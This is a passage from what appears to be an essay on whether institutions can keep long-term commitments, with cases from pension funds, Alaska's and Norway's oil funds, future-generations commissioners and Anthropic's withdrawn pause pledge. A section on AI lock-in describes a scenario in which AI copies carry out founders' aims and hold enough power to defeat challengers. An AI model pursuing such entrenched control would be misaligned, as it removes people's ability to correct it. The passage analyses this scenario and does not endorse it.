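| Concentrated power | No; money does not restore a say, and those in power can stop paying it | Only with control rights, which could themselves concentrate power | Only for owners with enough votes |
| Deaths and loss of rights | Partly, for survivors and families, and mainly through courts and insurance | Some, when an accident would also hurt the owners' portfolios | None for people without shares |
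| Extinction or permanent loss of control | None | Owners have a reason to prevent it, but most lack the power to stop a developer | None for future people, and little for anyone else |

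## Can an institution keep a long horizon under pressure?

Preventing a harm usually costs money now, and any benefit comes years later. Pension funds, foundations and states seem suited to this kind of spending because they expect to exist for decades. But the people who run them mostly leave much sooner, and they are under pressure from employers, voters and competitors to show results this year.

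### Thirty-year debts and one-year reviews

The $100 million that the pension fund owes in 25 years is a long-dated obligation. A long-term mandate is an instruction to look after the distant future, and an institution can have one without owing anyone anything. Anthropic's trust, for example, has a long-term mandate but no long-dated obligations. In either case, the people who make the decisions may have short terms of office or elections coming up.

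Suppose a developer takes a risk that raises this year's revenue but could ruin the company in year 15. If a fifth of a pension fund's trustees leave each year, only about 3.5 percent of today's trustees will still be there by then. Matching the fund's assets to the pensions it owes doesn't reduce this turnover.

Annual reviews make a long horizon harder to keep. A fund manager who sells AI shares because she thinks the developers are reckless may be proved right in year six, but her clients may have dismissed her in year three. Amit Goyal and Sunil Wahal studied about 3,400 American pension plans and similar clients in "The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors" (2008). The clients tended to hire managers after good returns, and would have done about as well if they had kept the managers they fired.

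Elections have a similar effect. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra's "Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy" (2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, even though they estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Voters probably wouldn't reward a politician for spending money to make an AI disaster less likely, either.

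### Alaska's dividend

For more than thirty years, a formula in state law set the dividend from Alaska's Permanent Fund. In 2016, when legislators could not agree on how to close a multibillion-dollar deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed part of the money for the dividend (Bohrer, 2017, *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Walker’s veto of PFD funds*). The veto removed about half of what would have been a $2,000 payment per person (The Nome Nugget, *Alaska Supreme Court upholds reduction of PFD*).

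A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the constitutional amendment behind the fund let the legislature permanently commit its income to dividends without an annual veto. The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in August 2017. Unless Alaskans amend the constitution again, the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs", according to a justice quoted in *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker's 2016 veto* (Anchorage Daily News, 2017).

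Politicians have fought over the amount ever since. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends. The payment reached $3,284 in 2022, when oil was expensive and he was running for re-election, and it was back down to $1,000 by 2025.

Walker may not have been the short-sighted one. He said the cut was necessary to make sure there would be dividends in future, according to the Associated Press (2017). A dividend gives every resident a reason to defend this year's payment, but not necessarily the savings behind it. The constitution protects those savings, and no governor has been able to spend them.

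### Norway's 3 percent

Since March 2001, Norway has had a guideline that the government should, over time, spend no more than the expected real return on its oil fund. The government first estimated that return at 4 percent of the fund and has used 3 percent since the 2018 budget. Skjæveland (2026), the Finance Ministry official who led the group that designed the rule, reports in *Handlingsregelen 25 år* that nearly every budget of the past ten years has proposed spending 2.5 to 2.8 percent, except during the pandemic. The pensions magazine IPE counts 2020 and 2021 as years above the limit, though the guideline allows extra spending in a downturn. The government planned to return to well below 3 percent in 2022.

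The budget for 2027 shows how small the disputes over the limit can be. In October the government proposed to withdraw 608.4 billion kroner, or 2.7 percent of the fund, according to Solsvik and Wagner's *Norwegische Regierung will mehr Geld aus Staatsfonds entnehmen* (2026). On 25 November a deal with other parties added 7.4 billion kroner, or about 0.03 percent of the fund, according to NTB's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026). The deal includes cheaper diesel and more money for kindergartens and dental care.

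Although the percentage has held steady, spending has risen greatly because the fund more than doubled in value between the start of 2020 and the start of 2026. Withdrawals now pay for over a quarter of the state budget, according to the Norwegian government's *Fiscal policy in 2026*. Norway's Liberal Party argues that a 3 percent limit no longer restrains anyone. It wants a limit of 2.5 percent and a rule that the fund may never pay for more than a quarter of state spending, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Venstre vil ha strengere handlingsregel*.

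Norway also hasn't had to apply the rule during a long fall in the fund's value. Skjæveland says the fund's strong growth has made it less painful to return to the limit after each crisis. If a crash in AI shares helped to cut the fund's value by 30 percent, the 2027 withdrawal would be 3.9 percent of what remained. To get back to 3 percent, the government would have to find about 140 billion kroner, more than 6 percent of the 2026 budget. The guideline lets it do this over several years, but that would mean several rounds of painful negotiations and probably an election.

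### Commissioners for people who can't vote yet

Israel, Hungary and Wales have each appointed an official to speak for future generations. The two offices with more power fared worse.

Israel's parliament created its Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and appointed Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge, to run it for five years. He could demand information from ministries and ask for time to prepare an opinion on a bill, which in practice let him hold up legislation. Many members came to resent the delays and the cost. When his term ended in 2006, parliament appointed no successor, and in 2010 it repealed the law.

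In 2008 Hungary's parliament elected Sándor Fülöp as ombudsman for future generations, who could investigate complaints and intervene against environmental damage. Two years later the Fidesz party won 53 percent of the vote but more than two-thirds of the seats, enough to write a new constitution by itself. In 2012 the new constitution merged Hungary's separate ombudsmen into one office. A deputy in that office still covers future generations but has less power to act alone.

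Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. The commissioner can review a public body's decisions and recommend changes, and the body must publish its reasons if it doesn't follow a recommendation. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a motorway that the commissioner had opposed, though the first minister also cited its cost. The commissioner can't block a project, so ministers have less reason to get rid of the office. Ministers also set its budget.

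### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out dangerous levels of capability, such as helping someone build biological weapons, and the safeguards each level would require. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026.

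Anthropic (2026) said the levels were much harder to measure than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments had also moved slowly on safety, and one company could not provide some of the later safeguards alone. For instance, the research organisation RAND describes its highest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible".

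The company's main argument was that if one developer pauses and the others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) puts it. The race between two developers had the same problem, since holding back alone was worse than racing.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, is a fairly sympathetic review of the new policy. They accept the argument about competition, and add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level. But they think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own promises. They also think a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, which a published report is not. Dropping the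 pledge to pause worried them less than it worried others, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and partly because the pledge had always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", while the second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones.

Other critics were angrier in their replies to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong essay in which Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defended it. One commenter wrote that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time, and recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as binding. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. A third pointed out that Karnofsky and Dario Amodei stood to become very rich when the company went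 public. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected the policy to change fundamentally, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky did not work at Anthropic when it made the commitments.

Anthropic may be right that a pause by one company would achieve little. Even so, Anthropic itself decided whether the pledge still made sense, and a pause would have hurt its business.

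The current version contains a narrower promise. If Anthropic has a model that could automate its own research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. If it wants to go ahead mainly because competitors' models are dangerous too, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve its risk report. That nearly gives the trustees a veto when they would most want one. However, the board only has to consult the trustees before rewriting the policy. By July 2026 the policy had had nine versions in less than three years.

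### Why Norway's rule lasted longer

These cases are too few and too different to prove what makes a promise last, but they count against the theory that the promises hardest to change last longest. Alaska's constitution protects the savings in the state's fund, and they have lasted. But Norway's rule is only a guideline, which an ordinary majority in parliament could drop, and it has lasted 25 years. The only change to its percentage, from 4 to 3, made it stricter.

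Perhaps it matters more whether the people who can change a promise would gain by breaking it. Israel's legislators could remove an official who slowed them down, and Anthropic's board could drop a pledge that might have made the company fall behind its competitors. Norwegian politicians could also win votes by overspending. But Skjæveland recalls that those who adopted the rule remembered a crisis around 1990, when unemployment tripled and the country's three largest banks failed. Finance ministers from five parties have since followed the rule, and any party that broke it would give its rivals an excuse to do the same.

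Norwegians can also see a breach easily, because the government publishes the percentage every year. Anthropic's critics had nothing so simple to check, because even the company wasn't sure whether its models had reached the levels in its policy. Norwegian politicians explained the limit as cutting only what the forest grows, and officials dropped the rule's first name, the "chalk line", because chalk is too easy to rub out. People still find ways around a visible limit. Norwegian politicians and companies have proposed exempting investment and spending abroad, or using oil money before it enters the fund. There was also an attempt to avoid counting the cost of a lost frigate as ordinary spending.

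An independent income can protect an institution from people who object to its work. The commissioners in Israel, Hungary and Wales relied on budgets that politicians controlled. Denmark's industrial foundations are funded by dividends from companies they own, and some have lasted for over a century. Alaska's dividend comes from a large fund, but the legislature must still approve it each year.

Timing may have helped Norway as well. When parliament created the fund in 1990, officials doubted that politicians could leave the money alone, and forecasts soon suggested that no money would ever go into it. Skjæveland thinks these low expectations may be why the law's drafters could work in peace. This supports settling the rules for a public AI fund before it is worth fighting over, although Anthropic also made its pledge early and dropped it before the most demanding levels applied.

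### When nobody can correct the mistake

A promise that nobody can break may also do harm. When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be lent for 200 years to young married tradesmen who had served an apprenticeship. Such apprentices had almost disappeared long before the 200 years were up. But because Franklin had set an end date, people could then choose a new use for the money, which had grown to about $6.5 million.

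Anthropic's first policy could have aged just as badly. Anthropic wrote it in 2023, when language models were essentially chat programs. If nobody had been able to amend it, the company would have had to apply its original definitions to AI agents that run code and work on their own.

Advanced AI could make such mistakes last far longer. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the research group Forethought, argues that AI able to do every task as well as a person would remove several of the usual reasons institutions change: founders die and their successors have different views, officials have their own goals, and written rules leave gaps that later readers fill as they like. An institution could store its founders' aims in AI systems that apply them to new questions in great detail, and have other AI systems do the work of its staff.

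Running several copies of an AI system would guard against errors. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of misreading the founders' aims, and the errors are independent, the chance that a majority gets it wrong is about 0.03 percent with three copies and 0.001 percent with five. If the copies' aims might shift with experience, the institution could restart an original copy and use it to judge the hard cases.

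*AGI and Lock-in* concludes that an institution like this could pursue its aims for millions of years. But it would need AI that reliably does what its founders intended, which nobody knows how to build, and enough economic and military power to defeat any challenger. The paper claims that this is feasible, not that it is likely. A trust that has to obey courts and governments would be far less permanent. Still, if Anthropic's founders had got something wrong, even a century of perfect obedience to their founding documents would be a long time to follow a mistake. Voting among copies wouldn't correct it, because voting removes only random errors and every copy would share this one.

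A society might also end up with a permanent institution without choosing to. If there were a 1 percent chance each year of setting up an institution that nobody could remove, the chance of having one after a century would be 63 percent. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that some permanence might be good, for example to protect basic rights or to stop anyone from imposing worse values forever. It suggests that an institution might resist all changes except those from accepted sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

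### Expiry dates, rotation and large majorities

An expiry date forces the supporters of a rule to argue for it again. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, the law on nuclear accidents, for an initial ten years and used a later renewal to make reactor owners share the cost of accidents. But a good institution can lapse because nobody bothers to renew it. Israel's legislators ended their commission by leaving a job vacant, four years before they had to vote on it. It may therefore be safer to put expiry dates on technical details, such as the definition of a dangerous model, and make the regulator permanent.

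Rotation limits how long one person's views can dominate. If a body's five members serve staggered five-year terms, a new government needs three years to replace a majority. But rotation changes very little if the members choose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do.

Requiring a large majority protects a rule from a government that is popular for only a year or two. It also protects bad rules, since 60 percent of legislators could want to fix one and still fall short of two-thirds. The protection can also fail, as it did in Hungary, where a party with 53 percent of the vote rewrote the constitution alone.

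The table applies both worries to the institutions that might hold or monitor stakes in AI.

| Holder | What could shorten its horizon | What it could fix in place | What might help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pension and index funds | Yearly comparisons with an index; trustees who leave before the losses arrive | A duty to own whatever is in the index, including a reckless developer | Judging managers over longer periods; reviewing voting policies on set dates |
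| Investors worldwide | Daily share prices and the freedom to sell | Founders' extra votes | An expiry date for those votes unless other shareholders renew them |
| Public wealth funds | Elections, deficits and voters who expect a dividend | A ban on selling AI shares; a state that depends on AI profits | A published spending limit; permission to sell gradually |
| Trusts and foundations | Pressure from staff, investors and suppliers; rules that let others overrule the trustees | An outdated purpose, in the hands of people who pick their successors | Some outside appointments; a court or public official who can update the purpose |
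| Regulators without shares | New governments, budget cuts and the hope of a job in the industry | Old definitions of danger; licences that keep out new developers | Money from a levy; staggered terms; technical rules that expire |

A waiting period might help with both worries. Under Norway's constitution, parliament must propose an amendment before an election and pass it by two-thirds afterwards, so voters have a say in between. A developer could promise six months' notice before loosening a safety rule, while remaining free to tighten one immediately. If Anthropic had given such notice in February, its trustees, employees and regulators would have had until August to object or to write a replacement. However, a competitor could gain a lot of ground in six months, and the promise would need an outside enforcer to stop the board from cancelling the notice period too.
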